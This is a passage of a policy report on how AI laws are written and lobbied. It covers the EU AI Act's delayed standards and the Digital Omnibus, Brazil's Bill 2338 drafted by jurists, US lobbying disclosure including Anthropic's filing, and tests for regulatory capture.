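The Commission can also refuse a standard. Global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, according to Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair. But the Commission has already decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, cannot satisfy the Act's rule on quality management. That standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, the risk in Asha's case would be a lawsuit against the retailer rather than the software's unfair treatment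 of her.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy of the process. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission's review can stop a bad standard, but without public minutes, outsiders can't trace who proposed a clause in an approved one.

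### Late standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were far behind schedule. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar that set strict time limits for resolving comments. By February 2026, the Commission had still not approved any standards for the Act.

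Technology companies had employees on the committee, and their trade associations argued for delaying the law because the standards were missing. Nobody has produced evidence that these employees slowed the work on purpose, and the task was new and difficult. Still, companies had little to lose from late standards if legislators would respond by postponing the rules.

As an alternative to postponement, the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to do so, because it valued consensus among industry and society, but that it might fill the gaps with guidance.

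### The Omnibus, clause by clause

The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The Commission presented the package as a way to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives more specific reasons. Late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and legislators wanted to lighten that burden without reducing protection.

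Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers. The table adds what legislators finally adopted. DigitalEurope, CCIA and Dot Europe are associations that represent large technology companies.

| Subject | What industry requested | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
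| Start of the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after the standards appear | Delay of almost a year and a half | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Registering a system that its maker says is not high-risk | Dot Europe: no registration | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Google: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Wider use where "necessary" | Wider use where "strictly necessary" |

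The closest match is on the requirement that a company register its system in a public database if it exempts that system from the high-risk rules. Dot Europe asked for an end to this requirement, citing the article that contains it, and the Commission proposed deleting the relevant paragraph. The legislators then restored the requirement in simplified form, so the deletion, the campaigners' best example of influence on the proposal, did not become law.

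Google got most of what it wanted on sensitive data. To discover whether hiring software is biased against an ethnic group, a company usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data law protects. The Act had allowed only the makers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. The new law extends the permission to the companies that use those systems and to makers and users of other AI. A company can use the data only if other data would not work, though the company itself makes the first judgement about that. It cannot share the data and has to delete it once it has corrected the bias. The campaigners therefore go too far when they describe the change as a licence to gather sensitive data for training AI.

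The delay is harder to attribute to lobbying. CCIA had asked for a delay much like the one DigitalEurope requested, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. But the standards were missing, so the Commission had a reason to postpone the rules whether or not anyone lobbied it. The adopted delay also differs from what the associations requested. They wanted a year to prepare after the standards appeared, but the adopted dates are fixed, so if the hiring standards appear in October 2027, companies will have about two months to prepare.

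For Asha, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. Software already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly. Under the old date, a hiring tool first sold in autumn 2026 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements. Under the new one, its maker can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting them.

The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) examines eight proposed changes and counts seven as close to the positions of large technology companies. Only three of the eight concern the AI Act, and the other five concern privacy law, which the Commission proposed to amend in a separate bill. The campaigners chose which changes to examine, so their count does not measure how much of the whole package matches industry's requests.

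Their comparison leaves out much of the adopted law. The law bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but they must still take measures to support their learning. The law also removes the Commission's power to formally approve the code of practice through its own legal act, on the grounds that the code has limited legal effect.

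Critics have a stronger complaint, which is that the Commission presented the package without a comprehensive assessment of its likely effects. Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* makes this point and calls the estimates of savings one-sided. Without an assessment like the one behind the original Act, officials had less independent evidence to check what companies told them about costs.

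The Omnibus also requires officials to write more rules. Legislators moved machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the EU's separate machinery law. They made this change so late that the title of the Commission's proposal does not mention the machinery law. The Commission must now draft safety requirements for AI in machinery, which must match the AI Act's level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028.

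## Brazil: a bill drafted by a commission of jurists

Brazil's Senate asked a commission of 18 jurists to write the first draft of its AI bill. The commission held public hearings before publishing its text in December 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it the next year as Bill 2338. Senators kept its overall design when they passed the bill in December 2024 but rewrote its rules on liability and copyright. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still discussing it in October 2026.

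### Replacing a bill of ten articles

The Chamber had already passed a much lighter AI bill in September 2021. García and Venturini (2024) note in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* that it had only ten articles, mostly general principles. The Chamber used an urgency procedure that skips some of the usual formalities, and the committee's report, by Luísa Canziani, listed just three public hearings. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, objected that Congress had debated Brazil's main internet law for four years but this bill for only a few months. It also said the bill had no concrete way to deal with AI systems that put people at risk.

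In February 2022 Pacheco created a commission to write a replacement that would merge the Chamber's bill with two from the Senate. The jurists had to write the bill text themselves, unlike California's experts, who later wrote recommendations for legislators to turn into law. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the record of their first meeting, gives their deadline as 120 days, which the Senate later doubled. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur.

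Several members knew data protection law particularly well. Danilo Doneda had helped write Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, and Miriam Wimmer represented the authority that enforces it. Bruno Bioni co-directed Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights organisation that says it took part in the drafting through him (Data Privacy Brasil, 2024). Unlike Workday's draft, the commission's draft was independent of technology companies' lobbyists, but at least one member also helped lead a group that campaigned on the subject.

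### Who was missing

The commission had no engineers, since the Senate had set it up as a panel of jurists. More than 50 civil society organisations complained to Pacheco that none of the jurists was Black or Indigenous. According to press reports that García and Venturini cite, the public hearings were partly a response to this criticism.

The commission heard 61 speakers in April and May 2022, held an international seminar in June and received 103 written submissions. García and Venturini sorted the participants by sector:

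| Sector | Share of hearing speakers | Share of written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 41% | 12% |
| Business | 30% | 35% |
| Civil society | 21% | 18% |
| Government | 8% | 6% |
| Individuals | None | 29% |

Academics led the hearings, but businesses sent almost twice as many written comments as civil society did, mostly through trade associations. Engineers could testify, and one panel covered the security, accuracy and traceability of AI systems. But testifying gave them less influence than a seat on the commission would have, because the jurists decided what to do with the advice.

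The commission's report said the hearings had included people of many racial and gender identities. García and Venturini could not check this because the Senate published no data on participants' race or gender, and they did not want to guess from names. In the communications thesis *A Construção da Governança Algorítmica no Brasil*, Gomes (2026) counted 104 participants in the hearings of the Senate committee that later revised the bill. Only five of them (4.8%) spoke for Indigenous people, Black people, workers or artists. Women made up 26.9% of the participants, compared with seven of the 18 jurists on the commission.

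The jurists did discuss racism. Mendes said that they had paid close attention to structural discrimination in Brazil throughout their work. Their draft required makers of high-risk systems to use inclusive design teams, although critics had faulted the commission itself for lacking this kind of diversity.

### How the lawyers built the bill

The jurists split into five groups, and each proposed chapters of the draft. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of their final working meeting, names the five coordinators who produced chapters: Doneda, Wimmer, Bioni, Clara Iglesias Keller and Mariana Valente. The transcript is unusually direct evidence of authorship, although Mendes insisted that the whole commission had written the text together. The commission approved the report unanimously.

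Mendes described three main parts. The first gave rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk. People could learn in advance that they were dealing with AI, ask for an explanation, contest decisions that significantly affected them, and seek human involvement. The second part sorted systems by risk, and the third set out companies' duties, which were strictest for high-risk systems.

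The risk classes drew heavily on the EU's draft AI Act. At the first meeting, Cueva had cited its proposals on subliminal techniques and on exploiting people's age or disability. Both appeared among the jurists' three banned uses, along with social scoring by public authorities, which EU officials had also proposed to ban. The high-risk list included hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and medical diagnosis. But the jurists changed the EU draft's term for a company that uses an AI system from "user" to "operator", because "user" suggests a consumer in Brazil.

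Other parts of the model came from the LGPD, such as letting companies write codes of good practice for the authority to approve. The jurists also kept a feature of the Chamber's bill that left consumers' existing right to compensation intact. The law firm lawyers Palhares and Villela (2023) point out in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* that both texts drew on recommendations from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

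The lawyers' influence is clearest in the rules on civil liability, which decide who must pay for harm. Suppose a retailer in Brazil uses software that unfairly rejects Asha's job application. The draft listed hiring as high-risk, so the retailer and the software's maker would each have had to pay for their part in the harm, even if they had been careful. Asha would have had a much easier case than under Colorado's 2026 law. For a system outside the high-risk class, the draft presumed that the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

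The jurists left jobs, investment and the environment out of their draft. One member, Juliano Maranhão, explained that they had focused on the relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected. This was a natural choice for lawyers, but it meant unions would have to seek protection from automation later, when politicians controlled the text.

### What the Senate changed

Pacheco's bill largely used the jurists' draft, as the Senate acknowledged in a later committee report. In August 2023, the Senate set up a new committee to examine the bill. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, had helped create the commission of jurists, but he belonged to the main opposition party, the Liberal Party.

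The table compares the jurists' draft with the text that the Senate passed.

| Subject | Jurists' draft, December 2022 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from high-risk systems | Companies liable even without fault | Existing civil and consumer law, with courts considering the system's risk and autonomy |
| Copyrighted works | Research bodies, journalists, museums, archives and libraries may mine them for data | A narrower exception, plus disclosure and payment by commercial developers |
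| Social networks' recommendation systems | Not on the high-risk list | Not on the list, though committee drafts had added them |
| Live facial recognition by police | Only if a separate federal law allows it | Banned, with exceptions written into the bill |
| Regulator | For the executive to choose | A system led by the data protection authority |

Under the Senate's liability rules, Asha might still win without proving that anyone was careless, but a court would first have to decide which existing rules applied. This change benefited companies that had feared automatic liability. Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting the whole bill. They may have pushed for the change, but their resistance to the bill doesn't show that any of them asked for it.

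### Recommendation systems and a deal between parties

The dispute over recommendation systems, which select the posts a social network shows each person, peaked in December 2024. The jurists had not classed these systems as high-risk, but Gomes's committee did so in its drafts, which would have given the networks extra duties. Opposition senators feared that such rules would lead to censorship.

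On 3 December, opposition and pro-government senators contested two points in the report, and the rapporteur gave them 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco. Two days later the committee approved the bill after a deal. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had removed some passages amid a dispute over whether AI systems should have to protect the "integrity of information" and combat disinformation. The high-risk list also no longer included recommendation systems.

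Google and Meta benefited from the deletion, since both run large recommendation systems. But the opposition had its own political reason to want it, so the companies may have needed only to encourage senators who already agreed with them. Politicians had added the deleted text, so removing it returned this part of the bill to what the jurists had written.

### Copyright: a different lobby wins

The copyright rules moved further from the jurists' text, and away from what technology companies wanted. The jurists had treated data mining as a way to encourage innovation. Their exception let certain institutions copy protected works to analyse them, under conditions meant to protect their owners. It did not require commercial developers to pay anyone.

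Musicians, publishers and news organisations campaigned for payment, and the Senate gave them a chapter of their own. These elected politicians gave creators more than the experts had. If Alder trained a model on Brazilian songs and newspaper articles and sold access to it in Brazil, the Senate's text would require it to publish information about the protected works it had used and pay their owners, who could also refuse permission.

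The argument continued in August 2026, when Congress's advisory council on the media held a debate on the bill. Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) reports that participants discussed paying journalists and other creators whose work AI tools use. Sérgio Branco, of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, wanted openness about training data but warned against rules that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

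### Facial recognition and workers

Campaigners had less success on policing. In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) sent Gomes comments on his preliminary text jointly with several criminal-justice groups and *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Take my face out of your sights"), a campaign to ban facial recognition in policing. The Senate's text bans live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations and searches for missing people. Although this wording sounds stricter, it could let police start using the technology sooner than the jurists' draft, which would have made them wait for Congress to pass another law.

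Workers' groups also got less than they had hoped. Data Privacy Brasil said in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) that the final report contained setbacks for workers' rights and for the constitution's promise of protection from automation. It was also extremely worried about the manoeuvres of powerful industries. It still supported the report because the text kept the risk-based approach and sought a balance between innovation and rights.

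### How much the open process protected

The Senate kept the jurists' design through two years of bargaining. Its bill gave rights to people affected by AI, banned some uses and set stricter duties for high-risk ones. Senators did not return to the Chamber's ten articles, although doing so would have pleased many businesses. The jurists' unanimity probably helped, because opponents could not point to a rival draft by dissenting experts.

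But the draft's survival may owe less to the open process than to Pacheco, who had commissioned it, introduced it under his own name and presided over the Senate when it voted. A text written in private might have survived just as well with such a sponsor. Some of the draft's defenders also stayed involved. Data Privacy Brasil, whose co-director had helped to write it, supported the Senate's version and later sent its own proposals to the Chamber in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

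The process made changes to the jurists' draft visible but did less to prevent them. The Senate's website holds the jurists' documents, the written submissions and videos of the hearings, so anyone can see what the experts wrote before politicians changed it. Researchers can also follow the amendments. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee had received almost 200. Senado Federal records that the rapporteur accepted 26 in full and 23 in part in one version of his report.

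This record is less useful for the stages where the bargaining was hardest. The Senate's official history lists the senator who filed each floor amendment, but not any company or campaigner who may have supplied the wording. The committee approved the December deal by a symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Lobbyists who spoke at hearings in 2022 can be seen on video, but any who telephoned a senator during those 48 hours in 2024 may have left no public record.

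### The Chamber starts again

The bill then went to the Chamber, where a special committee began work in May 2025. Its chair, Luísa Canziani, had written the 2021 committee report on the lighter bill (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had to produce a new text. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings by the end of September, four times as many as for the 2021 bill.

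In June 2026 Ribeiro was still writing the text. He had called for a "living law" at a conference in Lisbon, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026), presumably meaning one that could change with the technology. Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported that he refused to add incentives for data centres to the AI bill and asked the Chamber to give priority to a separate bill on them. This kept one large industry request out of the AI bill, though the incentives could still become law through the separate bill.

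The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote that month. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that he wanted to talk to the Senate first. He had a practical reason to do so, because if the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can reject the changes. In July, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported a further delay until after the October elections.

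The executive has meanwhile supplied a companion bill that would create the national system for regulating AI (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, 2026). Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal executive bodies, so a court might have struck down a regulator designed by senators. The jurists had avoided much of this problem by letting the executive choose the regulator.

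In August the media council was still waiting for Ribeiro's report, so the Senate's version remained the latest full text publicly available for comparison. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber was considering the Senate's bill together with 37 others. Ribeiro can draw on any of them and is not required to consult the jurists.

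## Capture or expertise: what lobbying records and studies show

Lobbyists in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels have to disclose some of their work. Their filings show which companies and groups paid people to influence AI laws, and roughly how much. None of the three systems requires lobbyists to disclose the wording they propose, so the filings can't establish who wrote a clause, and they are even less useful for judging whether the clause harmed the public.

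### What lobbyists must disclose

Federal lobbyists file reports every three months. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by the office that checks federal programmes for Congress, lists the reports' main contents as the client, the individual lobbyists, the general subjects, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the money. California also requires quarterly reports. The EU's Transparency Register relies on a yearly declaration, and unregistered lobbyists generally can't meet senior officials.

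| | US federal | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Quarterly total | Quarterly total | Yearly estimate, within a range |
| Subject | General codes, plus bills or topics | Bills and agency actions | Laws and policies |
| Officials contacted | Chamber or agency only | Only those who received gifts or meals | Institutions publish many meetings separately |
| Position on a bill | No | No | No |
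| Proposed wording | No | No | No |

Some people who influence a bill's text never appear in these records. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a federal lobbyist as someone who is paid to lobby, contacts officials more than once, and, over three months, spends at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. Suppose a lawyer at Alder, the largest of the invented companies, spends two months writing a bill, and a lobbyist emails it to a senator's aide. The lawyer's time counts towards Alder's total because she was preparing for a contact with an official. But she made no contact herself, so the report does not name her, and it does not include the bill. If a law professor writes the same bill as an unpaid favour, nobody has to report it. The Lobbying Disclosure Act also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, and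 a company could argue that this covers a draft that a congressional office requested.

The federal reports are fairly reliable on what they cover. From a random sample of 101 reports, GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the money reported in 94% of all reports and the full list of lobbyists in 80%. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government jobs. However, the audit did not look for people who should have registered but hadn't, or check whether filers had reported all their lobbying.

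### One filing, line by line

Anthropic's federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June covers an eventful quarter. The company published its policy framework, the Commerce Department made it suspend foreign access to two models, and Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act. These are the main lines of the form:

- Line 13 asks for the company's total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The figure was $1.97 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).
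- Line 15 asks for a code for each general subject. Anthropic used seven, including computing, defence, health and energy.
- Line 16 asks for specific issues. Under computing, Anthropic listed nine broad topics, such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", then a federal rule, the federal budget and 14 named bills.
- Line 17 asks which parts of the government the lobbyists contacted. Anthropic named the House, the Senate, the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. The form doesn't ask for individual members or offices.
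- Line 18 asks for the lobbyists' names, and Anthropic gave seven. In its report for the previous quarter, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed that one of them used to be the White House's liaison to the Senate and that another had left a House member's office only that January.

The Great American AI Act is not among the named bills. It was still a discussion draft without a bill number, so Anthropic may have lobbied on it under one of the broad topics, or not at all. Even for the named bills, the report gives only phrases such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which don't show whether Anthropic wanted those provisions strengthened, weakened or removed.

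Anthropic had reported no contact with Commerce or the Treasury in the previous quarter, so the new contacts with Commerce may have concerned the June suspension. But Anthropic didn't have to give dates or divide the $1.97 million among the seven subjects, so the report doesn't show how much the company spent on safety legislation and how much on chip exports or children's use of chatbots. It also wouldn't show whether Anthropic had given its draft federal bill to congressional offices that quarter.

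### What the totals measure

These are Issue One's figures for federal lobbying on all subjects from April to June 2026:

| Organisation | Spending |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| TechNet | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | $60,000 |

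In the next quarter, Meta again spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO, a government watchdog group, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

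Such totals depend on what they include. POGO's percentage implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million from April to June, but Issue One's figures for them add up to only $4.4 million. For Google, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million, well below Issue One's figure for Alphabet. One possible reason is that a company's lobbying can appear in several filings. For example, the outside firm Fierce Government Relations filed its own *Lobbying Registration* to lobby for Anthropic. A company has to include its payments to such firms in its own total, so adding the firms' reported income to that total counts the money twice.

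Totals for AI as a subject are even less certain. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, put the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36% on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in early 2025, more than the record reported for the end of that year. The two estimates therefore probably count different things. Filers don't divide their spending by subject, so anyone calculating a total for AI has to decide how to count a report that also mentions taxes and trade.

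Counting people avoids that problem. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched federal filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers". They found that 3,570 people, 26% of all federal lobbyists, had reported working on these issues at least once in 2025. But this count gives someone who mentioned AI once in a year of lobbying on hospital budgets the same weight as someone who worked only on AI.

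Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each lobbyist once for every client. Of the resulting 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs, 82% involved corporate clients and 18% involved others, such as unions, universities and advocacy groups. The second group would include AI safety groups, but the report gives no separate figure for them. The corporate lobbying was not necessarily all against regulation, since most of the corporate clients were outside the technology industry and some AI companies support more oversight.

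State lobbying records show most clearly why spending is a poor guide to who wrote a bill. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from a group critical of corporate influence, found that OpenAI had reported more than $300,000 of lobbying in California for the 2025–26 session and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI had reported no spending in Illinois, even though a senator there had presented SB 3444, the liability bill linked to the company. A few lawyers can write a bill in a few weeks, and a friendly legislator can introduce it for free.

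### What studies of influence have found

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up. A company can succeed this way before anyone writes a draft. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts worried mostly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. These are opinions about how influence works, and the study didn't test whether any particular law had changed.

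Studies of model bills and sponsored bills have larger samples. Hertel-Fernandez based his conclusions about overstretched legislators on two datasets of ALEC's model bills. The data support the view that legislators borrow bills because they need help, but can't show what the same legislators would have written with more staff.

Kroeger's figures for California also suggest how much sponsorship is associated with success. If sponsored bills made up 40% of those introduced and 60% of those that became law, they passed at this rate compared with the others:

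(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 2.25

A sponsored bill was therefore more than twice as likely to become law. The sponsors' work may explain part of the difference, but sponsors also have reason to choose promising bills and effective legislators.

The most recent study of evidence and capture in AI policy deals with federal agencies, not legislatures. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and used a language model to extract every source the comments cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. One theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can match, but if they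 did this through public comments, businesses should have cited more research than others did.

This is good evidence against one route to capture, but companies can still influence officials in private meetings, which leave no comment to analyse. Tran and colleagues also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the agency had made no related change to the binding text. An official's acknowledgement of someone's advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice changed anything.

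No published study appears to link lobbying payments or meetings to changes in the text of AI bills. The ACLU and Brown University team compared bills with model texts but didn't use lobbying records. Federal filings would be a poor basis for such a study because each report covers three months, and a legislature can amend a bill several times in that period.

### When free help becomes capture

Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy treats a legislator's effort as a limited budget. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours a month for writing laws and spends 60 on housing and 40 on AI. A group that shares her views on AI offers 30 hours of drafting and research. Her office can keep the same split and get 70 hours of work done on AI, or it can move 20 of its own hours from AI to housing and get 50 hours done on AI and 80 on housing.

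The theory is mainly about effort, but a legislator also has to accept particular words. The 30 hours of help may arrive as a finished bill with a definition she doesn't fully understand. She may sincerely want to regulate hiring software and still introduce a bill that exempts most of it. A subsidy can therefore lead to capture even when the legislator agrees with the lobbyist's aims.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They object that scholars often see a rule that suits an industry and infer that the industry must have captured the regulator. Their standard can be applied in four steps:

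1. Describe what the public interest required, on grounds that others can challenge.
2. Show that the rule moved away from this baseline and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and did something that could have caused it.
4. Rule out other explanations, such as cost, a legal problem or a bargain between politicians.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one.

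### Testing the audit clause

New York's legislature removed a clause from the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have made large AI developers hire an outside auditor every year, and Illinois enacted a very similar clause in 2026. This is how the two decisions fare under the four steps:

| Step | Removal in New York | Enactment in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Outside audits, with time to prepare | Same |
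| Shift towards industry | Yes, no audits at all | Slight, because auditors report only material deviations |
| Industry action | Heavy lobbying, but no known request to remove the audits | Anthropic had concerns about the bill, but nothing links it to this wording |
| Other explanations ruled out | No | No |

The baseline is open to dispute. California's expert working group had recommended independent evaluation, while trade groups called Illinois's audits premature. The trade groups' argument supports delaying audits, but it doesn't justify dropping them altogether, as New York's legislature did. A committee of California's Assembly had proposed to start audits in 2030, and Illinois chose 2028.

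The case for capture in New York is weakest at the third step. Bores acknowledged that he had accepted most of industry's suggestions, but no known document shows that dropping the audits was one of them. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI helped to water down the New York bill, but it doesn't mention the audits. OpenAI's $140,000 shows only that the company lobbied in the state that year. To prove this step, a researcher would need something like an email from the spring of 2025 in which a company asked for the clause to be removed.

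Even that email would leave the fourth step unproven. Bores may have given up the audits to keep the ban on unsafe releases, which was still in the bill that passed in June. Other legislators may have doubted that enough auditors existed, or worried about a veto. It is reasonable to suspect capture, but the evidence doesn't establish it. If it was capture, it was probably weak capture, because the June bill still placed serious duties on developers.

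The Illinois legislature adopted most of what the baseline required. The remaining concession may be sensible, since auditors in other fields also concentrate on material problems, and a serious failure could be easy to miss in a report that listed every late form. OpenAI and Anthropic may have endorsed the bill to burden large rivals, but the law's threshold of $500 million in revenue exempts the small companies that would find an audit hardest to afford.

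The two cases also show a problem with the standard, which requires evidence of what companies asked for. Legislatures often keep that evidence private. A company that writes to a committee is easier to accuse of capture than one that telephones the bill's author, even if the call had more effect. A finding that capture is "not proven" may therefore reflect gaps in the records more than the company's conduct.

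### Remedies

One proposal is to make lobbyists disclose the drafts and amendments they give to officials, perhaps by attaching them to the reports they already file. This would probably not be much of a burden, since 85 of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's questions found the current reports very or somewhat easy to complete. But quarterly reports would often come too late to inform the vote. Colorado's legislature passed its 2024 act in four weeks, and California's made its last changes to SB 53 just days before the final votes.

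The European Parliament discloses outside input faster. Since 2023, its rules have required the rapporteur to attach to a report a list of the outside people and organisations that gave input on it. Members can see the names before the final vote, but not which words each one supplied. The rapporteur alone is responsible for the list.

The best evidence for disclosure comes from California, where bill analyses that name sponsors made Kroeger's research possible. This shows that disclosure helps researchers, but not that it improves laws. A rule requiring disclosure of written drafts would have covered Amazon's privacy bill in Virginia, but lobbyists could avoid it by making their requests orally.

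More technical staff would address legislators' lack of expertise, which is why they accept outside drafts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to large technology companies, which "are not disinterested". Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government, and Tanglis and O'Grady want Congress to strengthen regulators' technical capacity. Hertel-Fernandez's results suggest that legislators with more resources would rely less on model bills from business.

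California is a reason to expect only a modest effect. Its legislature is full-time and has more staff than most, yet outside groups still sponsor many of its bills. Staff may affect how well a legislature examines a draft more than whether it accepts one. The committee staff who analysed SB 53 did not write the original bill, but their committee's review made it stricter. Who pays the staff also matters, because a fellow's salary paid by a donor is another form of subsidy.

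The cheapest remedy is to publish every version of a bill with the changes marked. Software has made comparisons like LobbyPlag's much easier since 2013. Even without a copy of the lobbyist's text, marked versions can help narrow down the week and committee in which a change was made, as California's records already do for the removal of SB 53's audits. If the state had also required whoever proposed an amendment to sign it, the public would know who proposed removing the audits.
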